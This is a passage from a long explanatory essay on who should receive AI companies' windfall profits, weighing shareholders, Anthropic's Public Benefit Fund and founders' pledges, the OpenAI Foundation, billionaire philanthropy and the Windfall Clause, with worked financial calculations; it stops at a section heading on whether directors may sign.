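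Companies investing in AI could even lose money. US telecommunications companies raised their yearly investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000 because they expected an internet boom. Traffic did boom, but too many companies had built networks to carry it. WorldCom and Global Crossing failed, and investment fell to $49 billion by 2002, though the public went on using the fiber they had laid. Marciniak, who draws this comparison, adds that it is imperfect because AI chips lose value much faster than fiber, while the companies now buying them are on the whole more profitable than the telecommunications entrants were.

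The best reason to think AI might break this pattern is that AI can speed up AI research. If a company's models help it build better models, and those help it build still better ones, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement as making this its core business plan and saying that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic states in the amended filing that its models will soon be able to accelerate AI development "dramatically".

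Several pressures could erode such a lead or the profits from it. Rivals are pursuing the same plan and can hire employees who know the methods. Research also needs chips for experiments, so if computing power limits progress, producing ideas faster raises the price of chips, and some of the gain goes to Nvidia, TSMC and the cloud companies. However, a company with a much better model could keep it for its own use instead of selling access. It could then enter other industries, from drug development to finance, where it would compete with its former customers and take the profit itself.

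## The case for leaving the profits with shareholders

If an AI company keeps its lead and earns windfall profits, the money belongs by default to its shareholders. Defenders of shareholders think they should keep it, apart from ordinary taxes. They mostly make the same arguments for AI companies as for any other business.

### Risk, funding and taxes

Investors who funded AI development risked losing everything they put in. Someone who puts the same amount into ten young companies, nine of which fail, needs the tenth to return ten times that amount to break even. When WorldCom failed, its shareholders took the loss. On this view, a government or charity that claims a share of the gains only after a company succeeds is changing the terms after investors have already taken the risk.

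The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of the argument in a 1970 essay for *The New York Times Magazine*. He wrote that an executive who spends company money on a social cause is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the revenue, although no voter chose the executive to do either. Shareholders who want to give money away can use their own dividends.

The prospect of profit also attracts the investment that pays for new data centers. Suppose an investor in Anthropic's offering, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, saw a 5% chance that the company would be worth $25 trillion in ten years, roughly the value that windfall profits would imply. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that chance is worth about $480 billion today, or nearly a third of the price. If a new rule took half of the company's value in that scenario, this investor would pay about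 16% less for the shares, and Anthropic would raise less money from the same number of shares. An investor who ignored the possibility of windfall profits would pay the same price with or without the rule. The funding argument therefore depends on how much of today's investment comes from people hoping for extreme success, which nobody has measured.

Governments already collect a large part of what shareholders earn. The US taxes corporate profits at 21%, and a shareholder in the top bracket then owes up to 23.8% of any dividend. Together, these taxes take about $40 of every $100 in profit that a company pays out to such shareholders. The government collects less when the company reinvests, because shareholders owe nothing on a rising share price until they sell.

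### What stops a chief executive from spending the money

Chief executives have wide freedom over products, prices and hiring, but ordinary corporate governance gives them much less over profits. The board decides on dividends and budgets and must approve large acquisitions. Outside auditors check the accounts and report to a committee of directors, so an executive cannot easily hide a payment. If management wastes money and the share price falls, a buyer can acquire enough stock to replace the board. Directors tie much of an executive's pay to profits or the share price.

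Defenders of shareholders see these limits as a reason to prefer dividends to promised donations, which might leave managers directing far more money than they do now. But most of the limits are weak at the leading AI companies. Founders' votes rule out a hostile takeover of Alphabet, Meta or Anthropic. Auditors can confirm that a company recorded a gift correctly, but it isn't their job to judge whether the gift was wise.

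Pay and share ownership restrain a founder less than they appear to. If a founder with 2% of a company persuades the board to spend $1 billion on a pet project, the founder's shares lose about $20 million and other shareholders bear the remaining $980 million. The founder will want to go ahead if the project is worth more than $20 million to them. This problem, which the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling analyzed in 1976, gets worse as the manager's stake gets smaller.

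Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could use its board majority to restrain the founders, but trustees without shares have no personal reason to insist that profits go to shareholders.

### How many people own stock

The claim that ordinary savers own shares holds for a little over half of American families. Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*, reports from the Federal Reserve's latest survey that 56% of families owned some stock in 2025, including through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. Only 19% owned individual shares. Among those families, the median holding was $30,000, but a few very large portfolios raised the mean to $524,300.

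Stock ownership rises steeply with income. In the 2022 survey, 34% of families in the bottom half by income owned stock, compared with 95% in the top tenth (Beren 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*). The median holding among stock-owning families in the bottom half was $12,600.

The richest 1% of households held 50.9% of stocks and mutual funds by value in the second quarter of 2026, worth nearly $33 trillion, while the bottom half held 0.6%, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the top 10% owned 88%. Households between the median and the top 10% include many of the pension savers in the shareholder argument. Their share fell from 21.2% in the third quarter of 2002 to 11.6% in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund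 Shares*.

These figures probably understate how widely stock is owned. Liverance notes that the 88% covers only stock outside retirement accounts, where many middle-class families keep most of theirs. Some of the decline since 2002 may reflect a shift into these accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* also include shares in privately held corporations, which belong disproportionately to founders and wealthy investors.

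Americans are much more likely to own stock than people in Britain, France, Germany or Canada, according to Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023). Some foreigners own stock indirectly, through their governments. Norway's public wealth fund, for example, owns roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares on behalf of fewer than six million people.

### An index-fund saver and a founder

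An index fund buys a small piece of every company in a market, so its savers automatically own a little of any AI company the index includes. Suppose a saver has $50,000 in a fund that tracks the whole US stock market, and the market is worth a round $70 trillion. Suppose also that an AI company becomes $1 trillion more valuable while the value of every other company stays the same.

1. The market rises by $1 trillion ÷ $70 trillion, or about 1.4%.
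2. The saver's $50,000 grows by the same percentage, a gain of about $714.
3. A founder who owns 2% of the AI company gains $20 billion, as much as 28 million such savers together.

The saver earns less if the AI company grows at the expense of other listed companies, because the fund owns those too. If the AI company gains $1 trillion and the others lose $1 trillion in total, the saver gains nothing, while the founder still gains $20 billion. Many index funds also weight a company by only its freely traded shares. Anthropic and its existing holders sold about 6% of its shares in the November offering. If the fund counted only that 6%, the saver would gain about $45 from a $1 trillion rise, though this would increase as staff and early investors became free to sell.

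If windfall profits raised Anthropic's value from $1.5 trillion to $25 trillion and other companies kept their value, the saver would gain about $17,000 and a founder with a 2% stake would gain $470 billion. But if the same technology eliminated the saver's $50,000-a-year job, the gain would replace about four months of wages.

Many households would get far less than this saver. Suppose the original $1 trillion went entirely to America's roughly 134 million households, in proportion to the stock they hold outside retirement accounts. Households in the richest 1% would receive an average of about $380,000, and those in the bottom half about $90.

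### Bostrom's open global investment

One response to these numbers is to make it easier for more people to invest. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that people and governments around the world should be able to own shares in the companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Bostrom describes the model as close to the status quo and tentatively offers it for comparison with a government-run project or a new international organization.

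In the fullest version, an AI company goes public and sells its first shares to a wide range of buyers. Anybody can buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Shares with ten votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, while founders and other key parties might receive shares with 1,000 votes. Investors from any single country could own up to perhaps 20%. Governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares for people too poor to invest.

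Bostrom also proposes a stronger board, which would meet more often than usual and have its own resources for internal oversight. The host government would keep its power to block dangerous products. In comments on the LessWrong version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom calls this a dual veto, because a risky project would need approval from both the company and the government. A government-run project would need only the government's approval.

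Most of the other safeguards protect investors from that same government. It would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company could place data centers in several countries, so that no single government could seize them all. Bostrom also suggests giving cryptographic keys to a group of countries, with the data centers shutting down if too many of those countries withheld approval.

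The proposal relies on property law because Bostrom considers it more dependable than treaties. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue in US courts. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. A political agreement might also offer little protection. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue cooperating on atomic energy after the Second World War, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

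Bostrom also wants politicians and wealthy people to own shares so that they will oppose any attempt to seize the company's property. This would make the property safer, but it would also give these people a reason to fight higher taxes on AI profits, which could make redistribution harder. Under the proposal, tax revenue is one of the ways that non-shareholders would benefit.

Bostrom compares his open investment model with nationalization using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. The coefficient for global stock ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. It would be about 0.96 for a nationalized AI project if Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, owned it equally and everyone else owned nothing. By this measure, open investment is slightly more equal.

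The comparison assumes that ownership of AI companies would resemble ownership of stocks in general. Anthropic's ownership is narrower, with its founders and employees holding more than a quarter of the company. The ranking also depends on where a person lives. Dividing $1 trillion equally among roughly 340 million Americans, as some versions of universal basic capital would, gives each about $2,900, four times what the index-fund saver gains. Most people outside the US would get nothing from that division, but they would gain from open investment if they or their governments owned shares.

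Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence. Tax revenue would go mainly to the country where the company is based, which is one reason other governments might prefer a jointly owned project. The US might also refuse to sell its strongest models abroad, even to countries where shareholders live, and China would probably continue its own programs. Bostrom intends the arrangement only for the period before superintelligence, after which people may need to rethink governance altogether.

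Some readers doubt that the US would keep its promises to foreign investors. Bostrom replies that there is still plenty of foreign demand for American assets and that yields on 30-year government bonds are not high by historical standards. This is reasonable evidence that investors expect the US to repay its debts, but much weaker evidence that a US government would let foreigners keep the profits from a technology with great military value.

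### Early gains and missing votes

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all private at the time of Bostrom's assessment in June 2025. By the time Anthropic and SpaceX listed, private investors and staff had made most of the early gains. Anthropic's founders and employees now have as much wealth as the bottom third of Americans combined, according to a comparison Smith cites.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, objects to this in the LessWrong discussion. Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, partly to avoid endorsing another AI company that might increase the risk of catastrophe. Dai thinks open investment would legitimize enormous rewards for founders and early investors who made the world more dangerous.

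Bostrom answers that people invested their time and money under the existing rules, so there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterward. Governments could still add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. A founder who owns 2% of a company would not reach that bracket until the company was worth $50 trillion. Bostrom offers this bracket only as an illustration, but a tax meant to address Dai's objection would have to start far lower.

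People who invested at a $1 billion valuation took a risk that justifies a high return, but few people could take that risk. US law generally limits private share sales to institutions and wealthy individuals, partly to protect small savers from losing their money. Pension funds and university endowments do invest in private companies through venture capital funds, so some early gains reached a wider group. One commenter on Bostrom's proposal suggests requiring AI companies to list publicly. If they had to list while still young, more people would share in both the gains and the losses.

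Public shareholders also have little control over what they own. Founders can outvote them at most of the leading companies, and fund managers usually vote on behalf of index-fund savers. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies, and compares these fund managers to elected representatives. The comparison overstates savers' influence, because citizens have one vote each and can remove a representative, while savers' influence depends on their wealth and most of them choose a fund for its low fees. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate on LessWrong, lists the host government and the companies' leaders as those who would control a project under Bostrom's model.

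Defenders of shareholders can reply that investors knew about the unequal votes when they bought, and that they can receive dividends without having votes. A dividend is the same for every share with the same economic rights, so founders cannot pay themselves one without also paying the other shareholders. But this protects investors only if the company pays a dividend, and Anthropic has told its investors not to expect one.

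## The case for company funds and founders' giving

Anthropic has promised some of its shares to a fund for the public benefit, and its co-founders have pledged to donate most of their wealth. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI owns about a quarter of the company. Supporters of these arrangements think the people who built the companies should direct the giving because they understand the technology, can decide quickly and change course easily, and can send money to any country.

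Dario Amodei defended this kind of giving in a January 2026 essay, quoted in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026). He wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help with the inequality AI may cause, and criticized people in the technology industry who call philanthropy "inevitably fraudulent or useless." He added that a problem this large will need progressive taxation as well as private giving.

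### Speed, flexibility, knowledge and reach

Speed matters most if AI eliminates jobs faster than legislatures respond. During the pandemic in 2020, a privately funded program called Fast Grants promised scientists a decision within 48 hours and gave out more than $50 million. Governments can also pay quickly once they have decided to. The US Treasury began sending a first round of relief payments, worth more than $250 billion, about two weeks after the president signed the law authorizing them. Private donors therefore save time mainly by deciding faster, and mostly on projects too small or too experimental for a legislature to take up.

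Flexibility lets a company try something and drop it if it fails, which is how Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, describes the company's Claude Corps program. Anthropic pays the program's members and gives at least 400 host organizations $10,000 each and free use of Claude. She told Fortune (2026) that others, "whether that's public or private," might build on the idea and learn from it.

AI companies also see what their models can do, and which tasks customers use them for, before any government does. That could help them notice early which workers are about to lose income, but it is much less useful for working out what would help those workers. In 2010 Mark Zuckerberg gave $100 million to improve schools in Newark, New Jersey. Harvard researchers later found that by 2016 students were making faster progress in English, but not in math. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching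 plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology barons who thought their professional expertise made them wise donors. Buchanan welcomed the company's commitment and recommended that it support existing, effective nonprofits.

The companies' strongest advantage over governments may be their ability to give abroad, since a government answers to its own voters. At the November 20 closing price of $88.91 a share (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), the shares in Anthropic's fund were worth about $75 billion. Divided equally among Americans, that would be about $220 each. Among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, it would be about $94 each, which is a month's income for someone at that line.

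Founders can limit their giving to people in one country. The day after Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk promised to give every American child a share in SpaceX in 2027 (Marketplace, *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?*, 2026). Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, puts Musk's gift at $10 billion, or about $137 for each of some 73 million children.

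### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the fund on October 18, 2026, in *Investing in the public benefit*. The company committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and said the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose 50% above a baseline. Stockholders had not yet approved the commitment as of October 21, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic has since placed the shares in the fund, so stockholders presumably approved it.

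The announcement mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations" as possible uses of the fund. Its main example is help for workers whose jobs AI makes less secure. Anthropic had already set aside $200 million to study and address that problem, and it expects that bolder measures may be necessary. It did not name any recipients or say who would choose them. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that the company promised details of the fund's governance in the following months, along with a report on progress toward its mission.

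The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Zuckerberg also chose an LLC for his philanthropy. Bill Gates used a private foundation, a type of charity that usually gets its money from one donor or family and that the law treats very differently from an LLC.

- A private foundation must pay out about 5% of its assets each year, which for $75 billion would be $3.75 billion. An LLC can pay out nothing.
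- A foundation must publish a tax return that lists its grants. An LLC has no such duty.
- An LLC can invest in businesses and make payments to people who don't qualify for charity.
- A donor to a foundation can usually take a tax deduction at once. Anthropic gets no deduction until the shares go to a public charity.

A private foundation would probably also have had to sell most of its Anthropic stock within several years, because tax law limits how much a foundation can own of a business that its insiders control. Anthropic could therefore have had a good reason to choose an LLC even if it wasn't trying to avoid the payout and disclosure rules. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an LLC is in a "gray area" because it can give outside traditional charity, where the benefit to the public can be unclear.

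Anthropic has promised that none of the fund's Anthropic shares will be used to fund lobbying or political donations in any country. US law bars charities from election campaigns and restricts their lobbying, but those rules don't apply to an LLC, so the promise takes their place. It covers only the fund's shares, so Anthropic and its founders can still spend their other money on politics.

Placing shares in the fund did not by itself move any wealth out of Anthropic. If the company paid a dividend, the fund's part would go to an entity that Anthropic owns. Other shareholders bear the cost only when the fund gives shares away, or sells them and gives away the money. Mittendorf called the announcement "an intention to do things in the future rather than an act now." Anthropic is the LLC's only owner, so it could normally rewrite the LLC's rules unless it signs an agreement with an outside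 party that prevents this. Its status as a public benefit corporation is a weak safeguard, because no court has yet held such a company to its mission, according to *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of seeking public favor while keeping control and resisting disclosure. But because Anthropic made the announcement before its November offering, people who bought at $83 a share cannot say that it changed the terms afterward. Jay Ritter pointed out that these investors could "know what they're buying."

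### How far the fund's stake could grow

Anthropic's rule for adding shares can be read in two ways, as the AI-written article *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) points out. If each step requires the company to grow by 50% from the previous step, the thresholds are 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times the baseline, and so on. If Anthropic measures every step from the baseline, they are 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the baseline, and so on.

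With V as the company's value and B as the baseline, the number of steps is the whole-number part of:

- ln(V ÷ B) ÷ ln(1.5), if the steps compound
- (V ÷ B − 1) ÷ 0.5, if Anthropic measures them from the baseline

After a tenfold rise, the first formula gives 5.68, or five full steps, and the second gives 18. The table assumes that the board adds the full 2% at every step and that each addition raises the fund's stake by two percentage points.

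| Company's value | Fund's stake if steps compound | Fund's stake if measured from the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times the baseline | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 7% | 9% |
| 5 times | 11% | 21% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |
| 25 times | 19% | 101% |

A tenfold rise from a baseline of $1.5 trillion would make the fund's stake worth $2.25 trillion on the first reading and $6.15 trillion on the second. The stakes would be smaller, about 14% and 34%, if Anthropic issued new shares for each addition that also diluted the fund's earlier holding.

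The October announcement does not make clear which reading applies. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, summarizes the share classes but does not mention the rule. Compounding is the more likely intention, because at 25 times the baseline the other reading would give the fund more than the whole company.

The baseline also affects when the board can add the first 2%. If Anthropic chose its May valuation of $965 billion, the offering price already valued the company 55% above that, and the board could have added the 2% in November. If it chose $1.5 trillion, the company would first have to reach $2.25 trillion.

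The directors can also decline to add anything. This matters more as the company grows, since 2% of Anthropic was worth $30 billion at the offering and would be worth about $228 billion at the fifth compounding step. The board could therefore withhold the most money if the company made the windfall profits that people worry about.

### What founders and employees have pledged

Seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, nearly all of which is Anthropic stock. When Fore wrote about the pledge in January, Forbes estimated that each of them had $3.7 billion, so the pledge was worth about $21 billion in total. At a company value of $1.6 trillion, the pledge is worth about $127 billion, and each founder would still keep about $4.5 billion.

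The pledge does not appear to be legally binding. As announced, it names no charity and sets no date, and normally nobody can sue to enforce a general promise to give money away. Founders could bind themselves by signing a contract with a particular charity or by giving it the stock, which they could not then take back. Fore mentions critics who say that most signers of the Giving Pledge, a similar promise by billionaires, have not yet followed through.

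Anthropic's employees have also promised to donate shares, and the company matches these gifts. In job advertisements, it once offered to add three shares for every one donated, on up to half of an employee's stock, and later offered to add one share for every one donated, on up to a quarter. Under the older terms, an early employee who gave away $5 million in stock could direct $20 million to charity, and other shareholders would bear the cost of the matching $15 million.

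Anthropic's match is a firmer commitment than the founders' pledge. The company's third-quarter accounts include a charge for the match, and companies normally record such an expense only when they have made a gift or owe one. Employees can still back out if they have only announced an intention to give, but they cannot take back shares they have put into a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity. There is no deadline for passing that money on to a working charity.

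Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledges, and the staff gifts and matching add up to roughly 20% of its shares. The fund accounts for 5% and the founders for about 8%, which leaves around 7% for staff gifts and the company's match. Thousands of employees choose where that last part goes, which spreads the decisions more widely than a single fund would. But these donors work for the same company, and many have similar ideas about which causes matter. AI safety groups that rely on their gifts may also hesitate to criticize Anthropic, particularly if the groups hold its stock.

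### The OpenAI Foundation as a giver

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with its own legal duty to pursue a charitable mission, so its shares no longer belong to the company. At the end of 2025, it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation granted about $41 million that year to more than 200 organizations, or roughly $200,000 each on average.

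The OpenAI Foundation's grants therefore came to about 2.5 cents for every $100 of assets. The Gates Foundation, with an endowment less than half as large, budgeted about $9 billion for 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because the OpenAI Foundation received its current stake only in October 2025 and could not easily sell shares in a private company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicts that the share offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organizations. The OpenAI Foundation probably already ranked among the largest by assets, but it was far from doing so by grants.

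Larger commitments followed. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation said it would put $25 billion into health research and protecting society from risks from AI, but gave no timetable. In 2026 it committed $1 billion while it built up its capacity to make grants. Even if it spent all of that in one year, it would be spending 0.6% of the assets it held at the end of 2025.

The 5% payout rule would require about $8.4 billion a year from assets of $167 billion. But the rule covers only private foundations, and OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as a public charity, so it has no fixed minimum payout. State attorneys general can still act against a charity that neglects its purpose.

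The Foundation's one respectable reason to wait is that its equity could grow, leaving it more to give. At OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion, the equity would be worth more than twice the 2025 figure, before allowing for dilution by new investors. But nearly all of the Foundation's assets are in one company, so a fall in OpenAI's price might wipe out money it could have spent on medical research by selling earlier.

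Many directors sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. They have reasons to avoid a large sale of the Foundation's stock, since it could lower the share price while the company is trying to raise money. The Foundation would still control OpenAI after selling. Directors with no role at the company would find it easier to base the timing of sales on charitable grounds alone.

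### The dispute over billionaire philanthropy

Long before AI companies had money to give, people argued about whether the very rich should direct large charitable sums. In *Just Giving* (2018), one of the best-known recent criticisms, the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich argues that a large gift is an exercise of power because the donor decides what counts as a public benefit. Voters can remove a politician who decides badly and customers can leave a company, but neither can do anything about a foundation, which may last forever.

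Taxpayers also help pay for these decisions. In 2026, an American founder who gives a public charity $100 of stock avoids up to $23.80 of federal tax on the gain and can deduct the gift from other income, which saves up to another $35. The government may therefore lose more than half the value of the gift, while the donor alone decides where it goes. This objection applies strongly to the founders' pledges, but much less to Anthropic's LLC, which gets no deduction until it gives to a charity.

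Reich's historical example is John D. Rockefeller, who in 1910 asked Congress to charter a foundation. To win support, Rockefeller's advisers offered to cap its assets at $100 million, to let senior public officials veto its trustees, and to have it spend everything within a century. Congress still refused, and in 1913 New York State chartered the Rockefeller Foundation without those limits. Anthropic has not offered any of these limits for its fund.

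Reich still sees a role for large foundations. They can support causes that most voters would neglect, and they can run risky experiments over decades, which is difficult for politicians facing elections and companies facing investors. When an experiment works, the public can decide whether to adopt it through government. Daniela Amodei's hope that others will copy the Claude Corps fits this defense well.

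Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defended billionaire donors in *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019). He argues that if billionaires get more criticism for funding vaccines than for buying yachts, more of them will buy yachts. He credits the Gates Foundation with saving millions of lives, and thinks critics should count the deaths that would result if they discouraged such gifts.

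Alexander also doubts that government spending reflects what the public wants much better than philanthropy does. Taxes pay for many things that voters dislike, and private donors have funded unpopular work that people later valued, including the development of the contraceptive pill. He adds that the federal government spends about 400 times as much each year as billionaires give away.

Much of the disagreement depends on where the money would otherwise go. Alexander's argument about yachts is persuasive when a founder has already earned a fortune and is choosing between charity and luxury. Reich's argument is stronger when the country is still deciding how to divide the wealth, because a generous pledge can weaken the case for a tax that would let voters choose. The country has mostly not yet decided how to divide windfall profits.

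The size of AI fortunes also affects both arguments. If Anthropic's value rose tenfold to $15 trillion, and the fund held 15% of the company and paid out 5% of its assets each year, the fund would give away about $112 billion annually, roughly as much as all American foundations gave in 2024. Federal spending, at around $7 trillion, would be only about 60 times that amount, though Alexander could still reply that the government is far bigger. But Reich's defense of foundations relies on many donors with different ideas, and one fund of that size would make up a large part of all foundation giving. His case for experiments also depends on outsiders seeing what a donor tried and whether it worked, and an LLC has no legal duty to publish either.

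## The case for binding commitments made in advance: the Windfall Clause

Anthropic's directors can decline to add shares to the company's fund, and its founders can put off their pledges indefinitely. The Windfall Clause is a proposal for AI companies to commit in advance, by signing a contract while enormous profits are still unlikely. The contract would oblige a company to give away a rising share of those profits if they ever came.

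The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* entry traces the idea to Nick Bostrom, who suggested in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a company could distribute its profits in the ordinary way up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and share everything above it with all of humanity. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed this into a detailed proposal, *The Windfall Clause*, at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. OpenAI helped fund the work and employed its lead author, Cullen O'Keefe. O'Keefe and colleagues write that they are "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt the proposal.

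### A promise made while it is cheap

The proposal depends on firms committing early, when the promise costs them little. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical firm that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it did earn that much, it would owe $488 billion a year under their schedule.

1. Money due in 41 years is worth much less today. If each year of delay reduces a payment's value by 10%, all the payments together are worth $64.9 billion now.
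2. The firm has only a 1% chance of ever owing them, so the expected cost is $649 million.

That expected cost is about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, then the most generous American corporate donor of cash, gave in 2015. The comparison makes the clause look expensive because it sets the whole cost of a permanent commitment against one year of gifts. The estimate also discounts by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method at a 10% rate is to divide by 1.1, which raises the expected cost to about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could afford either amount.

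The sum is much larger for a leading AI company in 2026. Suppose such a company has a 5% chance of earning 2% of gross world product every year, starting in ten years, and world output stays at the IMF's 2026 figure of $126.3 trillion. If the company did earn that much, it would owe $264 billion a year, and the expected cost of signing today would be about $56 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion might still agree, since this is less than 4% of its value, but its directors could hardly treat the cost as negligible. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as their prospects improved.

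### What a signatory would owe

The windfall function sets how much a firm owes at each level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the one below as an illustration. The dollar amounts are based on world output in 2026.

| Part of the firm's yearly profit | In 2026 dollars | Share owed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% of gross world product | First $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
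| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, as in an income tax. A firm that earned 5% of gross world product, or $6,315 billion, would owe:

1. nothing on the first $126 billion;
2. 1% of the next $1,137 billion, which is $11.4 billion;
3. 20% of the remaining $5,052 billion, which is $1,010 billion.

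The total is $1,022 billion, or about 16% of the firm's profit. The next table gives the same calculation for other levels of profit.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Yearly profit | Amount owed | Share of profit owed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | $632 billion | $5.1 billion | 0.8% |
| 1% | $1,263 billion | $11.4 billion | 0.9% |
| 5% | $6,315 billion | $1,022 billion | 16.2% |
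| 20% | $25,260 billion | $8,600 billion | 34.0% |

The last row is there mainly to show how the top bracket works. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any firm making profits of even 10% of gross world product, because at a 20% profit margin its revenue would equal half of the world's output.

As the 1% row shows, a firm that had just reached the usual threshold for windfall profits would give away less than 1% of them, about the same proportion as a typical Fortune 500 company already donates. Anthropic's fund holds 5% of the company's shares, and its share of profit after tax at 21% would exceed what the clause requires until the company earned about 1.2% of gross world product. But Anthropic owns its fund, whereas a signatory would owe the money to somebody else.

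Strad, a technology worker, wrote an introduction to the proposal on the EA Forum in 2025. One commenter called the proposal's brackets "way too mild" and its top rate of 50% far too low. Higher rates would raise more money from a company that signed, but would also make companies less likely to sign.

The 1% bracket is meant to give the firm and the recipient some practice with small payments before large ones fall due, not to raise much money. A firm that had been paying for years would also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant the promise to be binding. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco earned enough to enter this bracket. By 2025 Alphabet did too, with net income of more than $130 billion and the threshold at about $117 billion, but it would have owed well under $1 billion.

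### Why the rates rise in steps

A simpler clause could have a single cut-off, so that a firm would owe nothing if its profit was below 1% of gross world product and 20% of all its profit if it was above. A firm earning $1,262 billion would owe nothing, but one earning $1,264 billion would owe $253 billion. Its shareholders would be worse off than if it had stayed just below the cut-off, unless it earned nearly $1,580 billion. Managers expecting a profit between the cut-off and that amount would do better to keep it below the cut-off, for example by buying equipment the firm didn't need.

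Bostrom's ceiling avoids this sudden jump, but it gives shareholders nothing from any dollar above a trillion, so the firm would have no financial reason to earn more. With marginal rates of 20% and 50%, the firm keeps part of every additional dollar, at least before tax.

Measuring profit against world output also adjusts the threshold for economic growth. If AI made the world economy ten times larger, a profit of $1 trillion would be much less remarkable, and a threshold fixed in dollars would catch firms it was not meant to cover. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using estimates from a body such as the World Bank, so that the two sides don't argue about the size of the world economy every year.

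### The trouble with profit before tax

O'Keefe and colleagues define profit as income before income tax, and they set their brackets without accounting for what the firm pays to governments. US law lets a corporation deduct gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income. A firm earning 20% of gross world product would give 34% of its profit under the clause and, because of this limit, still pay at least another 19% in federal tax. Of each additional dollar of profit, 50 cents would be given away under the clause and about 19 cents would go to the government, leaving about 31 cents for shareholders before tax on their dividends.

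In a shorter version of *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggest excusing a firm from some of its obligation if the clause and taxes together become too heavy a burden. Basing the obligation on after-tax profit would also solve this, but it would let the firm's home country take money from everybody else. If the US raised its corporate tax, a US firm's after-tax profit would fall, and so would its payments to people in other countries.

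Profit before tax also depends on accounting rules. Anthropic's loss in the first half of 2026 was mostly an accounting charge that took no cash. A firm can also report a large profit while having little cash left, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over several years. It might report $2 trillion in profit after spending $1.9 trillion of that year's cash on construction. It would then owe $159 billion under the clause but have only $100 billion left to pay it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the accounting needs more work so that the clause does not penalize firms for sensible reinvestment.

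*The Windfall Clause* also considers basing what a firm owes on its market value instead of its profit, since managers would find market value harder to push down without angering shareholders. But a company with a high market value and no profit might then owe money it had not earned. A firm could avoid this by paying in shares. For example, it might give a nonprofit bonds that turn into stock once profits or market value pass a certain level, and existing shareholders would bear the cost through dilution.

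### Whether directors may sign

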